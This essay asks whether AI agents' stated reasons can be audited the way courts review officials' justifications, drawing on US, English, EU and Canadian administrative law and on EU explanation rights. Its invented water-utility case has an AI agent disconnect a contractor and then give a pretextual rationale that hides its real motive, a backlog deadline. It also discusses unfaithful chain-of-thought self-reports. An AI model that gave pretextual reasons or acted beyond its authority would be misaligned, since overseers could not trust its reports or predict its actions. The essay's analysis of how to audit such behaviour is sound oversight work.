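# Can an AI's stated reasons for a high-stakes action be audited like a legal justification?

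## Stated reasons, operative reasons and what it means to audit them

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can send email, change settings, run programs or lock accounts, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. Agents now take actions that matter to people outside the company that runs them, and they usually produce text giving reasons for those actions. This text is a stated rationale, whether it is written before, during or after the action. Auditing a stated rationale means checking it against evidence and a standard, much as an accountant checks a company's reported profits.

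Lawyers have long examined how human decision-makers justify their actions. Courts review the reasons that public agencies give. Governments that use force in self-defence must report it to the UN Security Council, and government lawyers review some actions in advance. Some legal scholars have proposed borrowing from this practice for AI, though parts of it apply much better than others.

### The water utility

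In an invented case, an AI agent guards a water utility's computer network. At 02:10 it detects odd log-ins on one of a contractor's accounts. It cuts off all of the contractor's access, not just that account, which stops remote monitoring at two of the utility's twelve pumping stations for five hours. The agent writes that an attack was imminent, that nothing else would have worked and that the harm was small.

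That note contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. "An attack was imminent" describes the threat. "Nothing else would have worked" is a claim of necessity, meaning that no less harmful option would have met the threat. "The harm was small" is only half of a claim of proportionality, which requires that the harm not be excessive for the aim, because it leaves out what the utility gained. An international lawyer would recognize the pattern, since governments that have used force tend to argue in a similar way.

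### Four texts an auditor might get

An engineer at the utility wants to know why the agent did it. She might get any of four texts, and their value as evidence varies a good deal.

The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, before its final output. Here it might run to several pages, in which the agent lists the log-ins, considers suspending the single account and looks up what else the contractor's connection carries. The agent wrote it before the cut-off, so hindsight cannot have shaped it, but it can be hard to obtain. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, expose the raw text, while the models OpenAI hosts do not offer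 it through the company's Chat Completions interface. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral among the providers that returned it as of March 2026. Whether the engineer can read the chain of thought may therefore depend on which supplier the utility picked a year earlier.

Summarised reasoning is a shortened version of the chain of thought, and it is all that some customers and outside evaluators can see. At Anthropic, a different model from the one doing the task writes the summary. If the summary never mentions suspending the single account, the engineer cannot tell whether the agent failed to consider it or the summarising model left it out. On the newer Claude models, even the summary is off by default, and the customer receives an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The company's server decrypts that copy when the customer sends it back to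 continue the conversation. A utility that never changed the default could therefore store the agent's full chain of thought but be unable to read it.

The agent also writes a short explanation for a reader to accompany the action, in this case the note with its three claims. Most people would call this explanation "the AI's reasons", but it need not match the chain of thought.

Finally, the engineer can ask the agent why it did not suspend just the one account. The answer is new text, written after the outcome is known and in reply to a question that may hint at the answer she wants. The model may have only the log she is reading to go on. Any reason in the answer that appears nowhere earlier is post hoc, meaning that the decision-maker first offers it after taking the decision. Models can be wrong about themselves even on trivial matters. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez,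 Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup table but, when asked, described the standard method of carrying digits. Asking for the original reasoning may not help either, because several current Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer.

### Explanation and justification

"The reason" for an action can mean what caused it (an explanation) or what counts in its favour (a justification).

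The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, uses a bank loan to distinguish the two. If the loan officer were in a brain scanner while she decided, the scan might correctly show that a certain region of her brain was instrumental in the refusal. The applicant would then know a cause of the refusal, but not whether the bank had treated him properly. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a justification, and a valid one under the rules of the market. "Your loan officer lost a poker game in which the stakes were loan applications" is an invalid one. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, likewise distinguishes explanation, which concerns a system's internal logic, from justification, which concerns legal, procedural and social norms outside the system. One of Górski's examples is a credit model whose explanation tool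 reports that the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. That explanation may be accurate, but it does not justify the rejection, and it might even be the applicant's best evidence in a discrimination claim.

Both writers conclude that the law should ask for justification and stop treating technical explanation as enough. Gillis and Simons agree, and add that the form of explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom. The contractor who lost access and a regulator worried about the water supply would need different accounts of what happened at 02:10.

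This is mostly right, but causes still matter, and Hadfield leaves room for them. On her account, people want the causal details only so far as causation bears on a rule about how such decisions may be made. They want to know that the decision did not depend on illegitimate factors. This exception is broad. Whether a decision depended on such factors is a causal question, and no argument for the decision can settle it, however good. A bank may have an excellent case for refusing an applicant and still have refused him because of his race.

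An auditor therefore has to ask whether a stated reason is good and whether it was operative, meaning that the action would probably have changed without it.

Philosophers similarly distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister might do so because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. In Othello's case, the motivating reason does not favour the action. He kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful, and infidelity would not have justified murder anyway.

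The utility can end up in either position. Suppose an intruder had stolen the passwords to all of the contractor's accounts, so that only a total cut-off would have kept him out, and everything in the agent's note is true. But the agent also had an instruction to clear its backlog of alerts by 03:00, and cutting off the contractor closed forty routine alerts at once. Someone re-runs the agent from 02:10 with the odd log-ins deleted, and it still cuts off the contractor. She then restores the log-ins and deletes the backlog instruction, and the agent suspends only one account. The note gave a good reason for the cut-off, but that reason had nothing to do with why the agent did it. Lawyers call a stated reason that hides the operative one a pretext.

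In a different version of the case, the agent would not have acted without the log-ins, so they were an operative reason, and the note correctly reports this. The note scores well on faithfulness, the degree to which a stated rationale reports the operative reasons. But the log-ins were a bad reason to act, because they came from one of the contractor's technicians working on a new phone, and the agent had a roster listing her for that night.

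Because the agent had the roster, most people would judge the cut-off more harshly than if the roster had been in a mailbox the agent could not open, although the log-ins were equally innocent either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this point using an example of Judith Thomson's, in which flipping a light switch at home will burn the neighbour through a freak coincidence nobody could foresee. One ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but one may given what one knows. An auditor has to choose between these standards before deciding whether a reason is good. Courts that review officials largely choose the second, by considering only the record, meaning the evidence and reasoning that existed when the official decided.

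The definition of an operative reason refers only to what would have changed the action, so applying it does not require settling whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. Nor does it require a full account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues, who are severe critics of chain of thought as explanation, accept that a faithful account may leave out most of what happened inside the model, provided that it identifies the causally important factors and how they relate. In one respect, a model is also easier to audit than the minister, because an auditor can rerun it with a suspected reason removed, whereas nobody can rerun the minister's decision without the husband to see whether she would still tax sugar.

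The log-ins and the backlog may each have been enough to trigger the cut-off alone. If so, deleting only one changes nothing, and a careless auditor would conclude that neither mattered. An auditor has to delete both together, and she also has to assess each claim in the note separately. "The harm was small" could be true even if the agent added it after settling on the cut-off. It would then be a good reason that was never operative, even if the claim about the attack was operative.

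### What a legal audit consists of, and why it relies on reasons

A legal audit needs a duty to give reasons (the decision-maker must state the grounds of a decision to those it affects or to a reviewer), a record, a standard for judging the reasons, a reviewer, and a consequence if the reasons fail. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) adopts a similar definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Of the five parts, the utility case has only a record, consisting of a note and perhaps some logs. Nobody has said who reviews the note, by what standard, or who answers for a bad reason, given that fining software achieves nothing.

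A standard is of little use if the claims are vague. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent can be audited only if four things are fixed in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "The harm was small" fixes none of these. It could be replaced with the claim that between 02:10 and 07:10 no tank at the two stations fell below the minimum level in the utility's current operating rules. The evidence would be logs from gauges at the stations, which the agent cannot alter, and a single reading below the minimum would refute the claim. Complete logs would then support or contradict it. If the gauges kept no log, Zhao's verdict would be "undecidable", and the auditor would name the missing record. "Nothing else would have worked" is harder to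 make auditable, since no log records how an untried option would have gone.

People rely on stated reasons mostly because they cannot supervise the decisions themselves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use law in the design of AI systems, gives reason-giving two functions. First, it makes decisions legitimate, practically because it helps others to oversee them, and morally because it treats the people affected as rational and autonomous. Second, it partly makes up for the public's inability to watch its agents decide in real time. Agencies, company boards and trustees all have wide discretion and know more than the people they act for, who cannot watch every decision, so the law has them account for what they decided. In American administrative law, the legality of a decision depends on the reasons the agency gave for it.

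This parallels the utility case, in which the agent acts in the middle of the night, faster than a person could follow, on more log data than a person would read. Kolt and colleagues suggest that legal institutions of reason-giving could serve as a blueprint for overseeing AI systems that people cannot otherwise understand. They propose requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, as the law expects of people, which could help where direct human oversight is no longer practical. They caution that technical methods of explanation, including monitoring the chain of thought, could help but are often unreliable and fail to describe adequately the reasons for what a system produces.

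That requirement tests whether the reason is good. It does much less to show whether the reason was operative, and this is where the analogy with human officials is weakest. An official who has to write reasons will usually have to read the file, and may change her mind while writing, so the duty improves the decision as well as documenting it. A language model, by contrast, can easily generate plausible reasons. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to have a Google AI service draft rulings on benefit claims for a human referee to approve, which was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale worries that the system will produce plausible rationales and that busy referees will simply sign them. The utility's agent could likewise write an impeccable paragraph on necessity after every cut-off, whatever the actual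 cause.

Reading the paragraph more closely would not expose this. Brandes distinguishes the merits of a decision from the fidelity of its record, meaning whether the record accurately describes how the decision was made, and points out that any procedure that reads only the record must give the same answer for a true record and a false one of the same form. Checking fidelity requires outside evidence, such as the items the record cites or a second record by someone the decision-maker does not control. The utility could check the agent's claim about the attack against the log-in server's own log. To find out whether the log-ins influenced the agent's decision, it would have to run the agent again without them.

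## What courts require when officials must give reasons

An engineer can re-run her agent without the log-ins, but a court cannot re-run a minister's decision. Judges who want to know why an official acted have had to rely on what the official wrote, what was in the file and, very occasionally, what the official said under oath. They have built judicial review on this evidence. In judicial review, the court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, which is a narrower question than whether it made the best choice.

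### What the court receives, asks and orders

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) arose from a plan to run Interstate 40 through a public park in Memphis. Federal law let the Secretary of Transportation fund a road through a park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary approved the route but made no formal findings explaining why. When citizens sued, the government submitted affidavits written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts based their decisions on those affidavits.

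The Supreme Court held that the lower courts should not have relied on the affidavits, which were written after the decision, and that the trial court had to review the full record that was before the Secretary when he decided. In such a review, the judge first asks whether the official had the power to act. She then asks whether the choice was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", a phrase from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies. This depends on whether the official weighed the relevant factors and avoided any clear error of judgement. Last, she checks that the official followed the required procedure. The inquiry into the facts should be "searching and careful", but the judge may not substitute her own view for the agency's.

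Bolinder (2026) insists that courts ask whether an agency had the power to act before they judge its explanation, because a court that starts with the explanation may approve a well-argued act that the agency had no power to take. The same mistake is possible in the water utility case, so an auditor should ask whether anyone had authorised the agent to cut off an entire contractor before asking whether its note is persuasive.

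A court upholds a decision that passes review, even if the decision looks unwise. If the decision fails, the court usually sets it aside and sends the matter back to the agency, a step called a remand. A successful challenger wins a reconsideration, but the agency may well reach the same result.

### Grounds fixed at the time

The rule against late reasons comes from a dispute over shares in a utility holding company. While the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud or concealment, but it required the managers to give up these shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while other preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company. The reason it gave was that courts had long forbidden people in a position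 of trust to trade in this way.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an order that stopped a company's managers from profiting on stock they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission had based the order on principles it said courts had already established, but the majority found that courts had established no such principles. The Commission's lawyers had a better argument. They argued that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the Commission's long experience of such cases justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the Commission might have been entitled to act on this ground. But the Commission had not done so, and its order had to stand or fall "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

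Courts are not this strict with Congress or lower courts. As Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, they regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons. The majority in 1943 explained the difference by noting that Congress had given this policy judgment to the Commission, so a court that supplied the missing reason would be making the Commission's decision for it.

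Justice Black, dissenting, thought it was pointless to send the case back, because the majority conceded that the Commission had the power to do what it did and was only asking for more words. He was partly right. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result on the basis of its own experience, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it, so the managers had delayed the outcome by four years but got no stock. But the second order rested on a real argument about conflicts of interest, which the managers could attack and other companies could apply to themselves. In the 1947 opinion, the Court also required agencies to state the basis for their actions clearly, so that no court is "compelled to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action".

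An agency whose stated reasons are inadequate has two options, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) depended on the difference between them. In 2017 Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended DACA, a programme that gave some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. Her only stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. A trial court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, then issued a memo that left Duke's decision in place and defended it on three grounds: the programme was illegal, its legality was at least doubtful, and there were policy reasons to end it anyway.

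The Court held that an agency may explain its original reasoning more fully but may not add new reasons. The agency may instead make a new decision for whatever reasons it likes, provided it goes through the required procedures again. Nielsen had expressly declined to disturb the old decision, so the Court disregarded her new reasons. Duke's memo failed because she had not considered whether to keep the protection from deportation and end only the work permits and benefits, or what to do about people who had built their lives around the programme.

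According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, Justice Kavanaugh would have counted the Nielsen memo, which he thought reasonably explained the decision. He has a point, since Nielsen was the responsible official, she wrote at a court's invitation, and everyone agreed that the department could end DACA if it followed the proper process. The majority answered that a new decision requires more than a new memo, because someone has to reconsider the problem and take responsibility for the outcome.

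The record rule also indirectly helps guard against pretext. A reason that was in the file before anyone sued can't have been invented for the lawsuit, so it is more likely to be the reason the official acted on. This isn't proof, because an official can record a false reason when making the decision. At the utility, the rule would admit the agent's note and its chain of thought from 02:10. The agent's answer to the engineer the next morning could elaborate on the note but could not add a new reason, such as a claim that the contractor had a history of breaches.

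The second route is harder to apply to an AI agent. A remand disciplines an agency largely because deciding again takes months of work, but a language model can produce a new rationale in seconds. To "deal with the problem afresh", as the Court put it, the utility would have to give the agent the original evidence without the original outcome and see what it decided.

### What makes a reason adequate

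American courts take their checklist from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, quotes it in full. An agency's rule is normally arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem";
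- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it; or
- gave an explanation too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

The case was about a safety standard that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Most manufacturers chose belts that the driver could detach. The road-safety agency concluded that many people would detach them and rescinded the whole standard. The Supreme Court found that this reasoning justified, at most, no longer accepting detachable belts as a way to comply. The agency still believed that airbags worked, yet it had not written one sentence about requiring airbags alone. The industry's lawyers suggested reasons against doing so, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court refused to consider them because the agency had not given those reasons itself.

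The Court also rejected the agency's treatment of the belts, though four justices dissented on this point. Surveys of drivers whose cars had automatic belts showed more than double the usual rate of use, but those drivers were not typical, and the Court accepted that the agency could discount the surveys. However, the agency could not merely recite "substantial uncertainty". It had also missed the obvious point that a driver must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so drivers are more likely to use it out of laziness. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the dissenters, thought the explanation "by no means a model" but adequate, and added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise its rules.

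An agency need not discuss every conceivable option. The airbag mattered because it was already part of the standard. By the same logic, the utility agent's note would fail because it never mentions suspending a single account, an ordinary option open to the agent. A reviewer could find this fault from the text and a list of the agent's permissions, without knowing what happened inside the model.

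It is uncertain how long this demanding standard will last. Pierce favours it but concedes that it fits badly with the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. When Congress passed the Act, the Supreme Court had last applied the arbitrariness test in 1935, when it upheld a rule because a lawyer could think of a plausible justification for it. In 2025 the present Court unanimously relied on the duty to explain a change of position, but most of its members are committed to reading statutes by their text. It is also unclear whether the duty binds the President, who has lately made many major decisions directly.

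English courts require less. The common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes do, and the House of Lords set the usual standard in *South Bucks District Council v Porter (No 2)* (2004). A planning inspector had allowed Mrs Porter, a Gypsy in poor health, to keep her mobile home on green-belt land, and the council complained that the inspector's reasons were inadequate. The Lords upheld the inspector's decision. Lord Brown held that reasons can be short but must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the decision went as it did and how the decision-maker resolved the main disputed issues, and they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made an error of law. A challenger must also show that the poor reasoning caused substantial prejudice.

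Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the legal acts of EU institutions to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of the right to good administration. The Court of Justice asks whether the statement shows the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the people affected to understand the measure and for the court to review it. It treats missing reasons and mistaken reasons as separate defects, so an institution can satisfy the duty with a clear statement and still lose because the statement is wrong. As in *Chenery*, an institution that gave no reasons at the time cannot normally correct the omission by explaining itself in court.

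The Supreme Court of Canada has come closest to reviewing the reasons themselves. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of foreign governments' employees. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Court asked whether the registrar's reasoning was internally coherent and defensible given the facts and the law. The reasoning failed because it did not address strong signs that the exception covered only children of people with diplomatic immunity. The Court also held that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the outcome, not merely reach an outcome that could be justified. The more a decision affects someone's life, the more the reasons must address its effects on that person. Unusually, the Court did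 not send the case back, because the only legally possible answer was that Vavilov was a citizen.

Legislators did not write these general duties with software in mind, and there are now additional rules specific to automated decisions. Some courts also weigh a measure's harm against its benefit, in a separate test called proportionality. In all four systems, though, a judge can apply the adequacy test by comparing the stated reasons with the evidence and the law, so the result does not depend on whether the official gave those reasons in good faith.

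### The presumption of good faith

Courts are reluctant to look behind an official's stated reasons and examine how the decision was made. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), companies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. The trial court let their lawyers question him at length about how he had reached his decision, how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way, because such questioning would destroy a judge's responsibility and officials deserved the same respect. The companies also accused the Secretary of bias because he had criticised an earlier ruling in a letter to the *New York Times*. The Court replied that the law assumes such officials to be "men of conscience and intellectual discipline".

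*Overton Park* turned this attitude into a rule. Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume an official acted properly until someone shows otherwise. If he made findings when he decided, a challenger needs a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before anyone may question him about his thinking. If he made none, as in that case, the court may call him to testify, because there may be no other way to review the decision. Officials thus have a practical motive to write down their reasons when they decide, since doing so protects them from cross-examination whether or not those reasons are honest.

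### The census case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the main exception. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided that the 2020 census would ask everyone about citizenship. The only reason he gave was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in elections.

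The Census Bureau preferred to rely on existing government records and predicted that a citizenship question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1 per cent. Ross answered that without the question the Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it asked. He also thought the predicted fall might have other causes. Chief Justice Roberts and four colleagues held that Ross had considered the evidence, weighed the risks and explained himself satisfactorily, which would have been enough for him to win if the case had ended there.

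However, the challengers had evidence beyond the officials' stated reasons. Soon after they sued, Ross disclosed in a supplementary memo that he had been considering the question for some time and that his own department had asked whether Justice would request it. This contradicted the impression that Justice had started the process. The government then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. The trial court also ordered Ross and a senior Justice official to give depositions, though Ross never gave his.

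According to this evidence, Ross began trying to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that period mentions voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get a request for the question from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office at Justice, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could act without a request. The civil rights lawyers at Justice showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General, and their letter drew heavily on material from Commerce. They then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data they had asked for.

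Roberts, now joined by the four liberal justices, concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived", because the sole reason Ross gave did not match what the record showed about how he decided. The duty to explain exists so that agencies offer "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can examine. Roberts found no single step improper, and he did not object to Ross arriving with a policy in mind or having political motives as well as the stated one. In the Congressional Research Service's (2019) summary, the evidence supported the decision, but the reason Ross gave for it made it unlawful. Roberts was the only justice in the majority on both points.

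Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He would have required proof that voting rights "did not factor at all" into the decision, and thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several motives. Ross had even changed his plan after hearing from the Bureau, combining the question with existing records. Thomas also suggested that the Justice Department had an innocent reason to decline the meeting, because the Bureau's staff only wanted to talk it out of the request. He predicted that opponents would now allege pretext against every major policy. Unlike Roberts, Justice Breyer and the other liberals would have held the decision arbitrary even if the stated reason was sincere, because the question would probably have made the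 census less accurate.

Thomas is right that each piece of evidence has an innocent reading, but together they are hard to explain away, particularly the search for any agency that would make the request and the lack of interest in the data once one had. The case for pretext took a lot of work to build, and it depended on officials having left candid internal documents.

The Court never learned Ross's real reason, which the trial court had described as unknown, and the holding did not depend on it. An auditor can likewise reject an AI agent's stated reason without finding the real one. If the utility's agent cuts off the contractor even when the log-ins are gone, the attack was not why it acted, whether or not anyone discovers the alert backlog.

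The remand had more effect than the one in *Chenery*. In principle Ross could have tried again with a better reason, but SCOTUSblog noted that the government had told the justices it had to finalise the questionnaire by the end of that month. The administration dropped the question in July.

### How seldom courts ask what moved the decision

Even the majority's test in the census case is much weaker than a test of faithfulness. Roberts allowed agencies to have unstated reasons, provided that the stated one is real. Suppose the utility's agent would not have disconnected the contractor without both the odd log-ins and the backlog of alerts to clear. A note that mentions only the log-ins would pass this test, because they did contribute to the decision. It would still mislead the engineer, who would not know that the agent disconnected two pumping stations partly because it had a deadline for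 clearing alerts.

When the law forbids a particular motive, courts ask whether that motive caused the decision. Under *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), if a challenger proves that race was a motivating factor, the government must show that it would have made the same decision anyway. This test is close to the definition of an operative reason. EU law has a related ground of review, misuse of powers, which requires objective, relevant and consistent evidence that a measure's exclusive or main purpose was something other than the stated one. Outside these exceptions, courts check that the stated reason is good and assume that it was the actual reason.

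The reasons for that assumption do not apply to a language model, so anyone who borrowed the American rules for AI would lack those grounds for keeping it. Thomas defended the presumption of regularity as respect for another branch of government, whose officers swear an oath to the Constitution. In *Morgan*, the Court also reasoned that interrogating officials harms their independence. A model has taken no oath, and re-running it a hundred times does not compromise its independence.

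### Whether reasons must be sincere

Roberts's "genuine justifications" and Thomas's complaint about judging "sincerity" belong to an older argument about whether a legal reason has to be the speaker's own. In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), the legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman defends a duty of sincerity for judges. He argues that because judges impose decisions by force on people who may disagree, they owe those people a justification that the judges themselves believe. He distinguishes sincerity from candour, the duty to disclose everything relevant. A judge may leave things out, but should not rest a ruling on an argument she thinks is bad. She can meet the duty of sincerity even if something else first moved her towards the ruling, as long as she believes her argument justifies it.

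Mathilde Cohen takes a more permissive view in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), doubting that a duty to give reasons always includes a duty to be sincere. There are good arguments for this view. Five members of a commission may sign one opinion for five different reasons, and it is not clear whose belief would make the opinion sincere. Whatever the members privately thought, the public can test the stated reason against the evidence and hold the commission to it in later decisions. Requiring sincerity also makes courts investigate states of mind, which they are poorly equipped to do, and lets every losing party allege that the stated reasons were insincere.

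The reply is that scrutinizing an insincere reason is wasted effort. Critics can refute it without changing the decision, because the decision never depended on it and the official can supply another. An insincere reason is also a poor guide to what the official will do next. If a commission says it refused a licence on safety grounds when it really wanted to protect a local firm, the next applicant may spend money on safety and still be refused.

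The permissive view seems tolerable for a one-off decision by a committee, provided that the stated reason is good enough to support the decision by itself. An AI agent is different because the utility will leave it running, and the engineer needs to predict what it will do next. If the backlog makes it disconnect contractors, she can't use even a flawless explanation about an imminent attack to predict when it will do so again. She needs the operative reason, whether or not a language model can be sincere.

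## Duties to explain automated decisions and whether a machine can meet them

Reviewing courts mostly check whether an official's stated reason is good. For some automated decisions, EU law also requires an explanation of how the computer actually reached its result.

### A phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, called CK in court papers, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the firm had scored her. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right covers at least decisions that a computer makes alone, using someone's personal data, and that have legal or similarly serious effects on that person.

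Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her information that showed very good credit standing, although she had been refused the contract because of her actual score. A Viennese court appointed an expert to help decide what else the firm had to tell her. The expert thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the information was true.

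The Viennese court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the firm. The EU judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The firm also had to explain any difference between the actual score and the one it had reported to her.

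The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. The judges derived this requirement from CK's right under the GDPR to contest the decision. She could not do so properly without understanding the reasons for it, and a plausible but false explanation would lead her to dispute the wrong reasons.

Their suggestion about changing the data is also close to a test for operative reasons. Suppose a lender replaces its scoring formula with a language model that reads each application and writes the refusal letter. The lender has no formula to summarise, and the letter may not report what led to the refusal. But the lender can change the income or address on the application, run each version several times because the model's answers may vary, and tell the applicant which changes would have got her the loan.

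Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and an Austrian statute generally denied access to information that would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This arrangement is sensible for AI, but it works only if the company has the information. A lender that rents a model and stores only an encrypted chain of thought would have nothing readable to show the authority or court.

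The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of other scores. CK may therefore receive an explanation that she can understand but that only the authority or a court can check for her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right is weaker when a person signs off on what a computer recommends, as happens in many important decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation using an AI system (the "deployer") bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and migration. A person may ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

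She asks the deployer, not the company that built the system. The deployer must give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right. It applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so someone in CK's position would still use the GDPR.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the CJEU's reading of the GDPR should carry over to Article 86 of the AI Act. Both laws use the word "meaningful" for the explanations they require, and both exist so that people can enforce their other rights. BEUC also wants official guidelines requiring deployers to give prompt reasons when they refuse an explanation. The argument for carrying over the CJEU's reading is reasonable, but the wording of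 the two laws differs. An employer could say that the system ranked the applicants and a manager interviewed the top ten. On a narrow reading of Article 86, that describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the applicant in eleventh place does not learn why the system ranked her there.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027 but did not change the wording of Article 86 or Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to it. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not move that date.

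However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A rejected job applicant could argue that Article 86 is in force and that Annex III lists the employer's system. The employer could reply that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amending regulation does not settle this dispute. Systems already in use by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As of December 2026, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

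### Whether the law needs motives

Legal scholars disagree about whether a machine can give the kind of reasons that administrative law requires. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) suggests that a highly automated government might readily satisfy established principles and even improve on current practice.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, are more doubtful. They are concerned with algorithms whose predictions people can neither understand nor independently check, such as a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend on bail. Defenders of these tools often say that the human brain is a black box too. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that this confuses causes with reasons, the distinction Hadfield drew with her brain scan of a loan officer. Nobody fully understands an official's neurons, but the official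 can state the considerations she acted on, and others can criticise them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that administrative law requires those considerations, which the algorithm does not reveal.

They also reject the idea that an agency can make up for this by publishing how engineers designed and trained the algorithm. They imagine an administrator who refuses someone a benefit and, when asked why, explains only how she got her job and what she does to avoid bias. The applicant learns that the office is well run but nothing about their own case. This is their best argument, and it would apply to any company that answered a complaint about an AI agent with a description of its safety training.

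They conclude that using such an algorithm has a moral downside that greater accuracy may often justify. But they fear that these downsides will add up, and that people will come to experience government as a force nobody can understand.

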